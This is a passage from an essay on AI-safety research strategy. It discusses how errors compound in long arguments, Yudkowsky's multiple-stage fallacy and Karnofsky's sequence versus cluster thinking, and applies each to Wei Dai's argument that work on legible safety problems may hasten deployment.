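The formula overstates the case for cluelessness, though, because it assumes that every new consideration is powerful enough to reverse everything before it. If researchers tend to find the most important considerations first, later discoveries will more often adjust a plan than overturn it. Bostrom himself recommended putting more effort into analysis and acting cautiously, especially where a decision can't be undone. He also advised people to assume that their options differ less in value than they seem to, which doesn't require treating them all as equal.

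### How far an unchecked argument can go

If one short argument can reverse a plan, longer arguments that follow the consequences further would help. Strategists rarely build arguments of more than a handful of steps, though mathematicians build ones with hundreds.

Errors accumulate. If each step of an argument has an independent 95 percent chance of being right, all twenty steps of a long argument will hold with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent. Now suppose that checking catches nine errors out of ten, so that only one step in 200 is wrong:

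| Steps | All correct, without checks | All correct, with checks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 99% |
| 10 | 60% | 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 90% |
| 50 | 8% | 78% |

Without checks, an argument is more likely wrong than right from its fourteenth step. With them, that point comes at the 139th.

In mathematics, a referee or a program such as Lean can check every step. But a strategist who wants to build on Dai's third line, that solving visible problems brings deployment closer, has to take it on trust or wait years to see what companies do. Even then, people will disagree about why the companies acted as they did. Most people would reasonably hesitate to accept an argument that added four more steps.

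This explains why strategy has few long arguments, but not why a short one came late. Since strategists can't build long arguments, one would expect them to have searched the short ones more thoroughly. But a person who has a good strategic idea gets no signal that it is good. Someone who found a better factoring method could show that it worked by factoring a larger number, while a person who noticed that safety work might speed up deployment had only a plausible idea, of a kind that colleagues had learned to distrust.

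AI systems may widen this gap. In *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, Dai discusses whether these systems' philosophical and strategic competence will lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. Progress in coding and mathematics will probably be faster because AI systems can often check their own work in those subjects.

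### When multiplying misleads

Yudkowsky has warned against the kind of multiplication in the table, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone lists the stages that must all happen for a claim to come true, gives each a moderate probability, multiplies them and gets a very small number. His best-known example is an August 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver, which listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him an even chance at each and arrived at about 2 percent, but Trump won the nomination the following year.

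The arithmetic is correct if each probability already takes the earlier stages into account. Yudkowsky thinks people usually fail to make this adjustment. A candidate who has survived three stages is evidently stronger than expected, so his chance of surviving the fourth should go up. People also hesitate to give any stage a probability close to 1, and they forget that the same outcome could happen another way.

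Dai's argument shows how much this can matter. Suppose a sceptic divides it into four claims: leaders wait for problems they can see, they overlook others, earlier deployment leaves less time, and researchers would have used that time well. If the sceptic gives each claim an 80 percent chance, the product is 41 percent. But the third claim is nearly certain, and raising it to 99 percent brings the product to 51 percent. A second route to the conclusion is that solving legible problems makes illegible ones worse. If that has an independent 30 percent chance of being right, the chance that at least one route holds is about 65 percent. These probabilities are invented, but the sceptic and the supporter could hold the same evidence and differ only in how they divided up the argument.

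The fallacy is a reason to be careful about treating steps as independent, and to ask whether the conclusion has other support. It does not excuse long chains of reasoning, because a proof with a false step still fails.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a related distinction in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). A sequence thinker breaks a decision into a chain of questions, takes the best guess at each, and accepts whatever follows. A cluster thinker looks at the decision from several points of view and weighs the conclusions, so that no single uncertain argument can outweigh all the others. Karnofsky thought cluster thinking leads to better decisions, but sequence thinking is better for producing and discussing new ideas.

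A sequence thinker who thought Dai's premises were probably true would stop working on legible problems. A cluster thinker would weigh the argument alongside Christiano's point about prerequisites and the general rule that good things are good, and would change course only a little. One reader who reacted in this second way had spent time the month before on how to prevent people from using AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. They said the post had "slightly" reduced how much they cared about the subject. That caution avoided a serious mistake if Dai is wrong, but if he is right, a field full of people this cautious will take a long time to act on his argument, even now that he has written it down.
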